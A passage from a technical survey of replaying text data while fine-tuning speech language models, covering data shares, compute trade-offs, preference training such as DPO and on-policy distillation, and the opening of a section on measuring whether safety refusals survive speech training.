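Part of the spread comes from measuring text share in different units. Text makes up 69% of Audex's tokens but 11% of its examples. That 11% is still more than twenty times the 0.5% in the three-stage experiment, so units cannot be the whole explanation. The match between the replayed text and the backbone's training data cannot be the whole explanation either, since Audex replayed the original data and still used the largest share.

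**Length of training.** The three-stage model learned recognition and synthesis from the same 960 hours of recordings, while Audex's audio data total 1.09 million hours. More steps on audio give the weights more chances to drift, and the late collapse of the single-stage run shows that a share of text can be adequate for a long time before it fails. This suggests that longer training needs more text, but no one has tested it by training the same speech model for different lengths of time.

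**Trainable weights.** Researchers have directly tested how the choice of trainable weights affects forgetting, but not how it affects the amount of text required. In the replay-free experiments by Yano and colleagues, training only newly inserted layers preserved far more text ability than full fine-tuning or high-rank LoRA did. Audex's warm-up test also shows that the choice of weights can matter more than the amount of text. A model with fewer trainable weights may need less replay, but confirming this would require an experiment that varies both. Training few weights doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its text ability, as VoiceTextBlender's speech-only version showed.

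**Speech output.** The evidence conflicts on whether models that produce speech need more text than models that only take it as input. In the three-stage experiment, synthesis did the most damage, which suggests that they do. In Audex, however, 59% text was enough while the model learned to generate audio, and it needed more once it also learned to understand audio. The three-stage model alternates words and speech tokens within an answer, whereas Audex puts its speech tokens in a separate block between special markers, so they may interfere less with ordinary writing. Neither project trained otherwise identical models with and without speech output.

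**Backbone strength.** A stronger text model has more ability to lose. Audex's backbone solves more than 90% of the problems in a national mathematics competition, whereas VoiceTextBlender's did poorly on school mathematics. Long chains of reasoning may also be more fragile than short answers, because one wrong step can spoil the result. This explanation is untested for speech. Kong and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Audex with the same recipe, and a first test would be to compare how much text ability it and the larger model each lost, but they give no scores for the text model the smaller one was built from. Small, heavily trained backbones may also have little spare capacity for speech, which would complicate the comparison.

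Differences in the text tests are the best-supported explanation for why the recommended shares of text differ, because researchers can check it by giving the same model several tests. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that adds vision and audio understanding to a text backbone. The model lost 1.0 point on MMLU-Pro, but 5.1 on LiveCodeBench and 7.0 on AIME. Qwen3-Omni shows the same pattern, and Audex's single-stage model passed most of its tests but failed almost completely at finding facts hidden in 256,000 tokens of text. A share of text that is enough for multiple-choice questions may therefore be too small for competition mathematics or long documents. The three-stage experiment used factual questions and IFEval, so its 0.5% share has not been checked on the tests that led Kong and colleagues to raise theirs.

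The scoring rule can also affect how much text appears to be needed. After Hsu and colleagues trained their model on speech, its accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 69.5% when the scoring program accepted the final number in any format. Accuracy rose from 8.1% to 68.7% when the program required the format used in the benchmark's own solutions. The original model rarely used that format, and the speech training data included examples of it.

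## What replay costs in speech skill

A larger text share preserves more of the backbone's abilities, but it can make the model worse at speech. Text takes training time from speech. The two kinds of data may also push the same weights in different directions, and text examples can teach the model to give answers that read well but sound bad aloud. Developers can avoid losing speech examples by training for longer, but this takes more computation.

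VoiceTextBlender's speech scores were nearly the same with and without text-only data, so replay can leave speech skill almost unchanged. The two studies that varied the share of text and measured both speech and text performance did so in pre-training, so they are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

### A fixed budget

If a developer has a training budget of one billion tokens and an hour of speech with its transcript takes 50,000 tokens, the budget covers 20,000 hours. If text-only data makes up a share p of the tokens, the developer can either keep the budget fixed and train on 20,000 × (1 − p) hours of speech, or keep all 20,000 hours and increase the budget to 1 / (1 − p) billion tokens.

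| Text share of tokens | Speech hours in a fixed budget | Tokens needed to keep all the speech (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20,000 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 19,000 | 1.05 |
| 15% | 17,000 | 1.18 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 8,000 | 2.50 |
| 75% | 5,000 | 4.00 |

When replay replaces speech, raising its share of the training data by 10 percentage points removes 2,000 hours of speech, whether the share starts at 5% or 50%. If the developer keeps all the speech and adds replay to it, the same increase takes more tokens at higher shares. Going from 5% to 15% adds about 0.12 billion tokens, while going from 50% to 60% adds 0.5 billion.

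SpeLangy, Apple's model trained on 60% text, shows how much computing time text can take at full scale. According to *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, each run took roughly seven days on 512 of Google's TPU chips. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, text took about four of those days.

The table treats every hour of speech as new. If the developer has only 2,500 hours, a speech-only run goes through each recording eight times, and a 50% text share reduces this to four. The four lost passes may have added little speech skill. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* cites evidence that repeated data remains useful to language models for up to four passes. Replay therefore sacrifices less speech skill when recordings are scarce than when the developer has more speech than the budget can cover.

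### What the sweeps found

To choose a data mix for the larger SODA models, their developers trained models with 150 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens each. They varied the share of web text from 0% to 50%, and the rest of the tokens came from recordings interleaved with their transcripts. They then measured how well each model predicted unseen speech and text.

Audio loss was no worse with 5% text than with none, but it rose at higher shares. Text loss fell most between 0% and 2.5% and kept falling as the share grew. Speech recognition and synthesis also got worse beyond 5%. Scores hardly changed for judging whether spoken sentences were grammatical or whether a recording kept the same speaker and background. The developers chose 5% and noted that others might accept weaker audio skills in return for more text knowledge.

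That 5% is more text than it seems, because SODA uses 100 audio tokens for each second of sound, plus about four text tokens for the transcript. If SODA used 12.5 audio tokens a second, as SpeLangy does, the same recordings and web text would give a text share of about 25%. A developer using a different audio token rate would need to convert the 5% threshold.

The sweep also cannot show whether the text interfered with learning speech or only replaced speech data. Every model trained on 10 billion tokens, so the one with 50% text had half as much speech data as the one with no text. Separating the two effects would require runs with the same amount of speech and different amounts of added text.

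*Latent Speech-Text Transformer* describes a similar test with much higher text shares. The model groups speech tokens into longer units, which shortens the sequences it processes. Its developers compared it with an ordinary speech model at speech-to-text ratios of 1:3, 1:2 and 1:1, or text shares of 75%, 67% and 50%. They trained both models for 200,000 steps at each ratio and tested them on written and spoken versions of HellaSwag.

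Changing the ratio from 1:3 to 1:2 raised the new model's spoken accuracy from 40.2% to 41.3%. Going to 1:1 barely changed it (41.2%) but lowered typed accuracy from 49.7% to 47.2%. The ordinary model gained 0.2 points on speech and lost 1.7 on text from the same change. When the developers repeated training three times in a related experiment, the standard deviations on HellaSwag were all below 0.8 points. The differences of 0.1 and 0.2 points are therefore negligible, but the 2.5-point loss is probably real.

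In this experiment, raising the text share from 50% to 67% did not reduce speech skill, even though it removed a third of the speech. This may be because the developers' training had already reused the speech data about six times, by their account, so a larger speech share would mostly have added more passes through the same recordings. Another possible reason is that HellaSwag tests understanding, which also hardly changed with the text share in SODA. The results might have been less favourable to text if the sweep had measured recognition or synthesis.

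SpeLangy's developers took its 60% text share from earlier work on multimodal models rather than from a sweep, because they wanted to preserve the backbone's text performance. They also gave text a 60% sampling weight in later fine-tuning, which mixed pre-training text with spoken conversations. In their experiments, replacing about a third of the web recordings with synthetic spoken questions and answers, while keeping the text share constant, raised average accuracy on spoken questions from 40.7% to 47.9%. A developer who loses some speech examples to replay may therefore be able to compensate by choosing the remaining ones better.

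*BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues, 2026) also compared a few mixes of text and speech while fine-tuning the speech recogniser Whisper for 102 languages. One of its methods gave the model a new vocabulary for each language and mixed text-only examples with recordings. Unlike replayed text, these examples were meant to help teach the language. Of the mixes tried, an even split between text and speech gave the best recognition. However, the paper is inconsistent about the other mixes. It lists them as 10% and 20% text, which would mean that more text helped, but it also concludes that a higher proportion of speech is better. The comparison therefore shows only that half the examples can be text without ruining recognition.

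### Conflict between the objectives

SpeLangy provides more direct evidence of interference. In most of the experiments, the model learned to predict both text and speech tokens. The developers also trained a version that read the speech tokens but did not learn to predict them. With the same data and 60% text share, this change raised average accuracy on spoken questions from 42.4% to 51.8% and on typed MMLU from 65.2% to 67.3%. The developers attribute the difference to a conflict between audio and text in small models.

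Removing the speech tokens from the loss also increased text's share of it, so speech understanding was better when text had more weight. This suggests that a model that only listens and writes can train on a lot of text without losing much speech skill, while one that must also produce speech is more likely to face a trade-off. The experiment did not vary the text share independently, so it does not show how large that trade-off is.

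Some of the conflict may come from starting with a text model rather than from replay. SODA compares 1.7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch and from an existing text model, both with 5% text. The model that started from text had a WER of 17.3% on recognition, against 7.0% for the one trained from scratch. The model that started from text kept an advantage in text knowledge, and the two were about equal at synthesis. SODA suggests that the text model's existing weights interfered with learning to transcribe. But that model's training was unstable, each version was run only once, and SODA notes that better settings might have helped.

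### When text weakens the link to speech

Research on adapting speech recognisers to new subjects shows that fine-tuning a recogniser's language model on text, with too little speech alongside it, can teach the model the vocabulary but also make it worse at interpreting speech. A bank, for example, could face this problem if it has plenty of text about its products but few transcribed calls.

In *Text-only adaptation in LLM-based ASR through text denoising*, Carofilis, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) propose as an explanation that training on text alone disrupts the language model's learned ability to turn the adapter's output into clean transcripts. The adapter converts a recording into vectors that resemble badly garbled text. In one example, the vectors for "yes that would be" lie closest to the tokens "mmy Z YesssS S SGS that Will B be S S".

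Their remedy is to mix four kinds of example in each batch:

- recordings from the original subjects, with their transcripts
- the garbled text that the adapter produces from those recordings
- the original transcripts with random misspellings
- text from the new subject with random misspellings

In every case, the model must write the clean transcript. The researchers consider it critical to include real recordings, even a small share, to keep speech and text aligned. They later found errors in their experiments and published a revision, so the original error rates are unreliable. *No Audio, No Transcripts, No Problem* (2026) uses the same mix to adapt a recogniser from documents alone, and likewise warns that training only on the new subject's text makes the alignment collapse.

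Bañeras-Roux, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation*, measured how much speech the mix needs. Their recogniser combined a speech encoder, an adapter and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and they adapted it by changing only LoRA matrices in the Llama model. On banking calls, its word error rate (WER) was 8.0% before adaptation. Adapting it with banking text but no banking recordings reduced this to 6.38%, while adapting it with recordings and transcripts reduced it to 4.55%, a further 1.83 points lower.

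Mixed batches closed that gap even when only 10% of the banking data had audio, or about three and a half hours. The recogniser did at least as well as one trained on all 36 hours of recordings without the additional text. The pattern was the same for talks about agriculture and musical instruments.

The text helped less as the amount of speech data grew. With all the available recordings, mixed batches of speech and text had a word error rate of 4.19% on banking, compared with 4.55% for speech alone. On agriculture, the rates were 15.91% and 16.04%. On musical instruments, mixed batches did worse, at 16.97% compared with 15.97%. That test had less than an hour of audio, so the one-point difference is weak evidence that adding text does harm.

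Replay should be safer than this kind of adaptation because it normally includes speech throughout training, and its text examples train the model to answer typed requests. The recognisers' text examples used the same transcription instruction as the recordings, so they directly changed how the model responds to that instruction. The results are mainly a reason to avoid following speech training with a long text-only stage. A developer who needs such a stage could include some recordings and track WER during it.

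### Written answers read aloud

A model can recognise every word of a question and still answer in a way that is hard to follow by ear. Text fine-tuning teaches chat models to write long answers with headings, bullet points, web addresses and nested sentences. A listener can't skim these or go back over them as a reader can, and a speech synthesiser may read out the symbols or drop them.

Replay can preserve this style along with the abilities developers want to keep. Self-generated replay is especially likely to preserve it because the training targets are the original model's written answers. Developers would not detect the problem from word error rate or accuracy on factual questions.

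Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the written style directly, though without replay, in *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*. They chose Japanese because its spoken and written forms differ markedly in politeness, sentence endings and grammar. Their model connects a Whisper encoder to a 7-billion-parameter Japanese backbone through an adapter. They first trained only the adapter, so the model's written style came from the frozen backbone. At this stage, the model's answers averaged 326 words, and about 13% of their characters could not be spoken.

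The researchers then trained the model on pairs of answers, one suited to speech and the other in a written style. For some pairs, people listened to synthesised answers and chose between them. For others, the model wrote several answers to a question and a larger language model scored each from 0 to 100 for how well it suited speech. The researchers kept a question only if its best answer scored at least 90, and paired that answer with ones that scored less than two-thirds as high.

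They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate model to score answers. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(β [log(P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻))]),

where P is the current model, P₀ is the model before preference training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how closely the model stays to P₀. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the spoken-style answer relative to the written one. The full objective also included ordinary SFT on the preferred answers:

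L = w · L_DPO + (1 − w) · L_SFT.

Zhao and colleagues tried values of w from 0.5 to 0.99. Higher values generally gave better spoken answers, which suggests that the model learned more from the contrast between the two styles than from imitation.

The researchers tested the result with SpokenElyza, a set they built of 34 Japanese requests with reference answers that a native speaker had checked by listening. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, giving a 3 to an accurate answer in written style. The researchers also used 36 similar requests with written reference answers to check for any loss in performance from the training. The table shows the effects of preference training and of a system prompt asking for conversational answers.

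| Version | Written-style test (out of 5) | Spoken-style test (out of 5) | Words per spoken-test answer | Unspeakable characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.97 | 2.91 | 326 | 13.5% |
| With the prompt only | – | 2.94 | 66 | 3.7% |
| With training only | 3.78 | 2.97 | 302 | 12.7% |
| With both | – | 3.44 | 78 | 3.2% |

The prompt alone made the answers much shorter but barely improved their grades, perhaps because the answers left out too much. Training alone changed little. The prompt and training together raised the spoken score by 18%, but training lowered the written score by 5%. With so few requests, these differences are only rough estimates.

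The trained model still wrote long answers when it did not receive the prompt, so it seems to have learned to speak well on request while keeping its usual written style. This is encouraging for replay, since developers could teach the model when to use each style by giving replayed text one prompt and spoken conversations another. Zhao and colleagues did not test that combination.

Developers can also limit the problem through their choice of speech data. When SpeLangy's developers prepared conversations for fine-tuning, they removed those with code or a lot of mathematics and shortened the assistant's answers before synthesising the speech. They did not measure whether the text data in the training mix made spoken answers longer or more formal.

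### When replay is nearly free

Replay does little harm to speech skill when a small share of text is enough, when the text mainly replaces repeated passes through the same recordings, or when the model only has to understand speech. It can improve speech skill if the model writes an answer before speaking it, as happened in the three-stage experiment from National Taiwan University. In these cases, the main drawback is probably the extra computation. Adding enough text to make up 15% of tokens, while keeping all the speech, makes a run only about 18% longer.

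Replaying text trades speech skill for text skill when new recordings are plentiful, the training budget is fixed, and the model must transcribe accurately or produce speech. The trade is steepest for backbones that need a large share of text. For Audex, Kong and colleagues used so much text that it roughly tripled the number of training tokens. Developers can compare a few text shares in short runs, holding the amount of speech constant, by measuring WER, listening to the answers, and checking text scores. Short runs can still miss late failures like the one in Audex's single-stage training, so the same checks have to continue through the full run.

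## Whether instruction following and trained preferences survive

Most of the text that developers replay is SFT data, which may not preserve what a chat model learned from preference training. In the three-stage experiment with a Llama chat model, replay prevented only about two-thirds of the drop in IFEval score. SFT and preference training both teach a model to follow instructions, so the remaining drop doesn't show that the model lost its trained preferences in particular.

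### What the tests measure

IFEval and its harder successor IFBench use a program to check whether a reply meets explicit requirements, such as a word limit. IFBench has 294 prompts and 58 kinds of requirement, and these kinds are separate from the ones its designers supply for training. A reply can pass these checks and still be dull or unhelpful.

ArenaHard v2 measures something closer to what preference training rewards. It has 750 prompts based on real users' requests, 500 about software and mathematics and 250 about creative writing. A language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model and estimates which a person would prefer. Such judges can favour longer or more elaborately formatted answers, and Kong and colleagues report scores without the optional correction for style.

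All of these prompts are typed. Tests of spoken conversation, such as VoiceBench, present requests as audio, and some also score how the model's reply sounds.

A model can nearly match its text-only counterpart on one test and fall well behind it on another. In the results that Kong and colleagues collected, Qwen3-Omni scored 55.1% on ArenaHard, compared with 56.0% for its text-only counterpart, but 52.4% on IFBench, compared with 62.2%.

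### Why good answers may not be enough

SFT raises the probability of the answers it trains on but does not specifically target bad ones. *GEPARD* (2026) describes this problem in a speech synthesiser whose output sometimes runs on. The SFT data contain no negative examples, so training does not actively penalise the fault. The developers therefore added DPO, the preference method that Zhao and colleagues used to make answers speakable.

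The DPO loss given earlier can be shortened to −log σ(βm), where the margin

m = log [P(y⁺) / P(y⁻)] − log [P₀(y⁺) / P₀(y⁻)]

measures how much more strongly the current model P favours the better answer y⁺ over the worse answer y⁻ than the reference model P₀ does.

A simplified model shows how this differs from SFT. Suppose the model gives every complete answer y its own score z, and P(y) is proportional to e^z. With a learning rate of η, one training step on the pair lowers the score of the worse answer by

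- η · P(y⁻) under SFT on the better answer
- η · β · σ(−βm) under DPO, which is ηβ/2 when m = 0.

Any particular hundred-word answer has a tiny probability, so SFT on the better of two answers barely changes the probability of the worse one. DPO lowers that probability however small it is. In a real network, the same weights produce all answers, so SFT on a good answer can also make a similar bad one more likely, such as one that opens with the same sentence.

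Self-generated replay should do better, because the original model's answers already reflect its preference training. However, the divergence it penalises, KL(original‖current), is not very sensitive to answers the original model avoids. Suppose speech training raises the rate of a certain kind of bad answer from one in a million replies to one in a hundred. If nothing else changes, KL(original‖current) is only about 0.010. The reverse divergence, KL(current‖original), is 0.082, about eight times as large, because it averages over the current model's answers.

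Developers can reduce the reverse divergence with on-policy distillation, in which the current model writes answers and a teacher model scores each token. This can correct bad answers that the current model has started to give, even if they would almost never appear in replay text written by the original model.

### Bringing text preferences into speech training

Developers could add a preference loss on text pairs to the speech SFT itself:

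L = L_speech + λ · L_DPO(text pairs).

The effect of this loss depends on the reference model, P₀. If P₀ is the finished chat model, m starts at zero, and DPO immediately pushes the model beyond its original preferences. If P₀ is the checkpoint from before preference training, m is already positive for pairs the chat model learned well. The push is weaker at first and grows if speech training erodes the preference, much as ordinary replay does. But this option requires the earlier checkpoint, which many developers don't release.

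Some speech projects combine the two kinds of loss the other way round, adding a supervised loss on good examples to preference training. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) trains on pairs of reasoning traces for spoken questions and adds −λ log P(y⁺) to the DPO loss, where y⁺ is the preferred trace. *EmpDPO* (2026), which teaches a synthesiser to emphasise chosen words, trains on 32 preference pairs and 64 replayed clips at each step. The replayed clips are speech, so they protect the synthesiser's existing speech skills rather than text preferences.

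OpenAI had earlier mixed objectives in this way for InstructGPT, introduced in 2022. Reinforcement learning from human preferences had lowered the model's scores on some standard language tests, so OpenAI mixed in gradients from pre-training text, which protected its general language ability. Speech developers instead need to protect the results of preference training while the model learns speech.

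Another option is to finish speech SFT first and then run a preference stage on text and speech pairs together. *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* describes the closest published example. The model's DPO data include general pairs about safety, helpfulness and style, and pairs drawn from six answers it generated for each prompt. The developers balanced each batch across input types and penalised drift from the SFT model. They do not say whether any pairs were text-only, so this may not be text preference replay. *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* lists speech and audio data for the model's preference stage and mentions no text-only pairs.

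*Voxtral* (2025) instead brings in text preferences through a reward model built for text. The developers replaced the audio in each conversation with its transcript and used the reward model to rank the speech model's written answers. They used these rankings for ordinary DPO and for an online version, in which the current model generates two new answers to each prompt during training. Both improved the answers, and the online version worked better. Because the reward model receives only the transcript, its rankings cannot reflect whether an answer suits the speaker's tone.

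A developer can also repeat the backbone's text-only preference training after the speech SFT. Audex provides the most detailed evidence on this approach.

### Repeating text reinforcement learning in Audex

Kong and colleagues started Audex's speech stages from the backbone's SFT checkpoint, then trained the model with a text-only reinforcement learning (RL) sequence very similar to the one that had produced the finished backbone. The table shows results from the first main audio stage to the end of training. The last column gives a distance between generated and real sounds on the AudioCaps test. Lower is better for this distance and for WER.

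| After this stage | IFBench (%) | ArenaHard (%) | Recognition, clean (WER, %) | Recognition, noisy (WER, %) | Synthesis (WER, %) | Sound generation (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-generation SFT | 50.9 | 67.7 | – | – | – | 59.3 |
| SFT with audio understanding added | 52.4 | 59.4 | 1.33 | 2.75 | 1.76 | 60.9 |
| Instruction-following RL | 78.0 | 52.2 | 1.34 | 2.77 | 1.75 | 65.3 |
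| Multi-domain RL | 78.5 | 48.8 | 1.36 | 2.73 | 1.76 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 80.2 | 75.7 | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.80 | 64.2 |
| RL from human feedback | 77.7 | 81.7 | 1.36 | 3.03 | 1.93 | 64.3 |
| Long-context RL (finished Audex) | 77.8 | 81.6 | 1.34 | 2.92 | 1.70 | 66.9 |
| Finished text-only backbone | 82.9 | 83.5 | – | – | – | – |

ArenaHard fell by 8.3 points when audio understanding was added to the training mix, even though text made up 69% of the tokens in that stage. MMLU-Pro fell by only 0.6 points, and IFBench rose slightly. Enough SFT text to preserve knowledge and the ability to follow checkable instructions may therefore not be enough to preserve the qualities that judges reward. Kong and colleagues do not explain the drop. The audio tasks, many of which have brief written answers, may have made the model's answers to text prompts less thorough.

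*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what each reinforcement-learning stage did in the backbone. The model usually wrote 16 answers to a prompt, and training raised the probability of those with above-average rewards. The first stage rewarded the model only for following instructions that a program can check. Yang and colleagues had found that this can lower ArenaHard scores, so they put it first and relied on later stages to raise the scores again. Audex's ArenaHard score also fell, by 7.2 points, while its IFBench score rose by 25.6. The next stage covered multiple-choice science questions, software tools and structured output, and the ArenaHard score fell again, to 48.8%.

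On-policy distillation then brought the largest recovery, of 26.9 points. In the backbone, the teachers were three of its own checkpoints: the SFT model for mathematics, a version trained on human preferences, and a version from the earlier RL stages. For each token y_t that the current model writes, the training signal is

a_t = log P_teacher(y_t) − log P(y_t),

which is positive when the teacher finds the token more likely than the current model does. A teacher's verdict on every token is much more informative than one reward for a whole answer. In a test on the backbone, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on ArenaHard's software and mathematics prompts from 71.5% to 85.5%. Training on human preferences from the same starting point reached 80.7% after 160 steps.

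Kong and colleagues do not say which models were Audex's teachers. If they reused the backbone's text-only checkpoints, Audex recovered its chat quality partly by imitating a model that had never trained on speech. If the teachers came from Audex's own training, Audex relearned the preferences without a text-only teacher. A developer who lacks the backbone's earlier checkpoints could use only the second procedure.

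The next stage used a reward model to compare pairs of answers, with prompts from human preference datasets and some synthetic safety data. It raised the ArenaHard score by another 6.0 points but lowered the IFBench score by 2.5. The final model scored within 1.9 points of the backbone on ArenaHard and within 5.1 on IFBench.

The IFBench gap probably appeared early in training. Yang and colleagues report that the backbone scored 83.1% after its instruction-following stage, while Audex scored 78.0% after the corresponding stage. The gap stayed about the same size through the later stages. Speech training may have made the model harder to train to follow instructions, or Audex may have started the stage with a lower score than the backbone.

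These results show that preference training can succeed after speech training, but they cannot show whether existing preferences survive speech training, because Audex started from a checkpoint with no preferences from reinforcement learning. A test of that would need to start from the finished backbone and compare its scores before and after the speech stages.

### Why speech skill changed so little

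Text-only reinforcement learning hardly affected speech synthesis or the recognition of clean speech. Errors on noisy speech rose from 2.75% to 3.32% after distillation and then fell to 2.92%. The clearest lasting change was in sound generation, where the AudioCaps distance rose by about 10%. The result on a second test, which used music, worsened by about 8%. Kong and colleagues consider these changes negligible for this measure.

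They explain the stability with an argument from *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the backbone's predecessor. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so useful old behaviours keep appearing and being rewarded. Training also optimises for a higher reward rather than an exact sequence of tokens, so it is less likely to overwrite a behaviour that already works. The rewards for different text tasks overlap, since most are higher for accurate, well-written answers. Forgetting can still occur when rewards conflict, as when one task rewards brevity and another rewards detailed reasoning.

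This argument fits text skills better than speech. These stages used no recordings and gave no rewards for speech, so they did not train recognition or synthesis. Speech more likely remained stable because the changes to the model were small. The backbone's five stages came to about 360 updates, at learning rates of 2 or 3 × 10⁻⁶. Audex's last SFT stage probably took around 39,000 updates, assuming full batches, at up to 2 × 10⁻⁵. If Audex copied the backbone's settings, a penalty for drift cannot explain much of the stability, because only the human-feedback stage had one.

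Some independent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning itself disrupts a model less than SFT does. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two on a 3-billion-parameter text model learning to answer science questions. With reinforcement learning, more of the model's internal circuits stayed intact, but the model learned the new task more slowly. Neither this experiment nor Audex compares the two methods on the same text after speech training.

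Text-only reinforcement learning may even help models answer questions about audio. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes work in which it improved audio question answering. The same work found that models could answer many of the test questions from the text alone, so a higher score on such a test is weak evidence of better listening.

### Which tokens should carry the preference

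When a model outputs its answer as both text and speech, a preference loss can apply to the text tokens, the speech tokens or both. Suppose an answer has 50 text tokens and 500 speech tokens. A DPO loss over the whole answer adds up the log-probabilities of all 550. If a person preferred the answer only for its wording, training still adjusts the probabilities of the speech tokens, which had little to do with that choice.

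*WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested two spoken dialogue models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio. It found that the text part of the preference gradient was much stronger than the speech part, and the two pointed in almost unrelated directions. Automatic judges also agreed with people more closely about an answer's content than about its sound.

The researchers trained on 13,500 spoken instructions. The table gives their results for VITA-Audio. OpenAudioBench tests knowledge and reasoning, and VStyle rates the expressiveness of spoken replies from 1 to 5.

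| Training | OpenAudioBench | IFEval, spoken (%) | VStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.0 | 26.2 | 2.55 |
| SFT | 50.7 | 28.4 | 2.59 |
| DPO on all tokens | 35.1 | 22.6 | 1.22 |
| DPO on text tokens | 54.4 | 32.8 | 2.56 |
| RL on all tokens | 55.4 | 29.4 | 2.43 |
| RL on text tokens | 56.2 | 30.2 | 2.56 |
| SFT on all tokens with RL on text tokens | 57.6 | 32.5 | 2.91 |

Applying DPO to all tokens severely damaged the content and sound of the answers. Restricting it to text tokens avoided nearly all of that damage and improved instruction following by 6.6 points, but the model's refusal rate for harmful requests still fell from 94.1% to 71.3%. The choice of tokens mattered less for reinforcement learning.

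The best version combined SFT with reinforcement learning in the loss

L = (1 − w) · L_SFT + w · L_RL(text tokens).

During training, the weight w rose when the model's sampled replies included at least one acceptable answer and their scores differed enough to be informative. It could not exceed 0.8, which left SFT at least a fifth of the weight to keep the speech stable. In a comparison of 80 pairs of replies, human raters preferred this version in 68.8% of cases and the original in 17.5%. When Chen and colleagues applied the reinforcement learning to all tokens in this combined method, VStyle fell from 2.92 to 2.50 and average accuracy on four spoken tests fell from 55.2% to 48.8%.

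*Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) had reported a similar problem. DPO on all tokens left the model's text and speech partly misaligned, so the developers removed speech tokens from the loss. The LongCat team instead trained the text and speech outputs together with equal weight, arguing that separate training makes the two less coherent. Their model predicts text and speech with separate output heads, which may change how the losses interact.

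WavAlign used only spoken instructions, so it did not test text replay. But it suggests that text preference pairs would be relatively safe to add to speech training. The pairs contain no speech tokens, so training on them cannot assign misplaced credit to speech tokens, though it can still affect speech through the shared weights.

### Whether typed behaviour carries over to conversation

A model can keep its preferences for typed requests and still converse less well by voice. Audex scored 81.6% on ArenaHard, far above Qwen3-Omni's 55.1%. On VoiceBench, Audex was ahead on checkable instructions, with 88.0% on the spoken version of IFEval against 80.6%, but behind on all three sets of open-ended requests that a judge grades:

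| Judged set in VoiceBench | Audex | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 87.4 | 96.4 |
| CommonEval | 82.7 | 90.5 |
| WildVoice | 78.2 | 90.5 |

The comparison understates any difficulty Audex has in answering speech directly. Kong and colleagues ran these tests as a cascade: Audex first transcribed the request, then answered the transcript as text. Its high IFEval score therefore reflects both accurate transcription and the ability to follow typed instructions. The lower judged scores may come from recognition errors, information missing from the transcript, or answers in a style the judge rated lower.

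*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* also describes on-policy distillation, which carries the text model's behaviour over to spoken prompts more directly than replay, which maintains it on typed prompts. The speech model generates an answer to a spoken request. A text teacher receives a transcript of the request and computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in that answer. A frozen copy of the speech model does the same from the recording, so that the model being trained also keeps behaviour that depends on how the request sounded.

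The model scored 53.9% on MultiChallenge, a typed test of following instructions over several turns, and 52.2% on a spoken counterpart. The previous release had scored 52.4% and 47.1%, so the spoken score rose more than the typed one. The two tests contain different conversations, so the difference between their scores does not measure exactly how much performance drops with speech. The developers also changed several parts of the training between releases and say their comparisons do not isolate the effect of any one change.

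### The missing experiment

We found no controlled test of replaying text preference pairs during speech training. The closest studies either use spoken prompts, do not make clear what text their preference data contains, or add reinforcement learning after speech training.

A clean test would start from a chat model whose developers have published their preference pairs and the checkpoint from before preference training. Researchers would train copies of it on the same speech and vary only the text:

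- no text
- the original SFT answers
- only the better answer from each preference pair, with the SFT loss
- both answers from each pair, with the DPO loss

The most informative comparison is between SFT replay and DPO replay, because they use the same prompts and good answers. If DPO preserved more, the worse answers, which SFT replay doesn't use, must have helped. If both preserved the same amount, developers could use SFT replay and avoid the extra computation, since DPO processes two answers per prompt and needs the reference model's probabilities for both. Researchers would have to tune λ separately for each loss, because equal values would not make the two losses equally strong.

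Another copy of the model could train on speech with SFT replay and then repeat a short stage of text preference training, as Audex did. This would show whether it is better to protect preferences throughout speech training or restore them afterward.

The scores should include IFBench, ArenaHard and the same requests read aloud, along with WER and the quality of synthesised speech. The researchers could also measure the preferences directly by comparing log P(y⁺) − log P(y⁻) on held-out pairs before and after speech training. A shrinking gap would show that the trained preferences were weakening, possibly before the model's answers had changed enough for a judge to notice.

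## Whether safety refusals survive

Developers want a chat model to keep refusing harmful typed requests after speech training, and to refuse the same requests when they are spoken. Text replay trains the model directly on typed requests, but it can help with spoken ones only if refusals learned from text carry over to speech.

The harmful-compliance rate is the proportion of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content instead of refusing. Suppose a backbone complies with 2% of typed harmful requests, and the speech model built from it complies with 5% of typed and 12% of spoken ones. The total increase of 10 points then has two parts:

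12 − 2 = (5 − 2) + (12 − 5).

The first 3 points are forgetting, and the other 7 are a failure to carry refusals over to speech.

No published experiment appears to have measured either part with and without text safety data in the speech training, and Peng and colleagues did not test VoiceTextBlender's refusals. LongCat-Flash-Omni's preference training included pairs about safety, and Audex's included synthetic safety prompts, but both were parts of larger mixes, so the effect of the safety data cannot be separated from that of the rest. The best evidence comes from related experiments on harmless fine-tuning of speech models, safety replay in text models, and safety training on recordings.

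A model can have a low harmful-compliance rate without being safe. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024) found that some speech models gave fewer harmful answers than their backbones only because they gave so many irrelevant ones. A model that refused every request would score perfectly, so researchers also measure over-refusal, using harmless requests that seem harmful, such as a question about how to kill weeds.

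### Harmless speech data can weaken refusals

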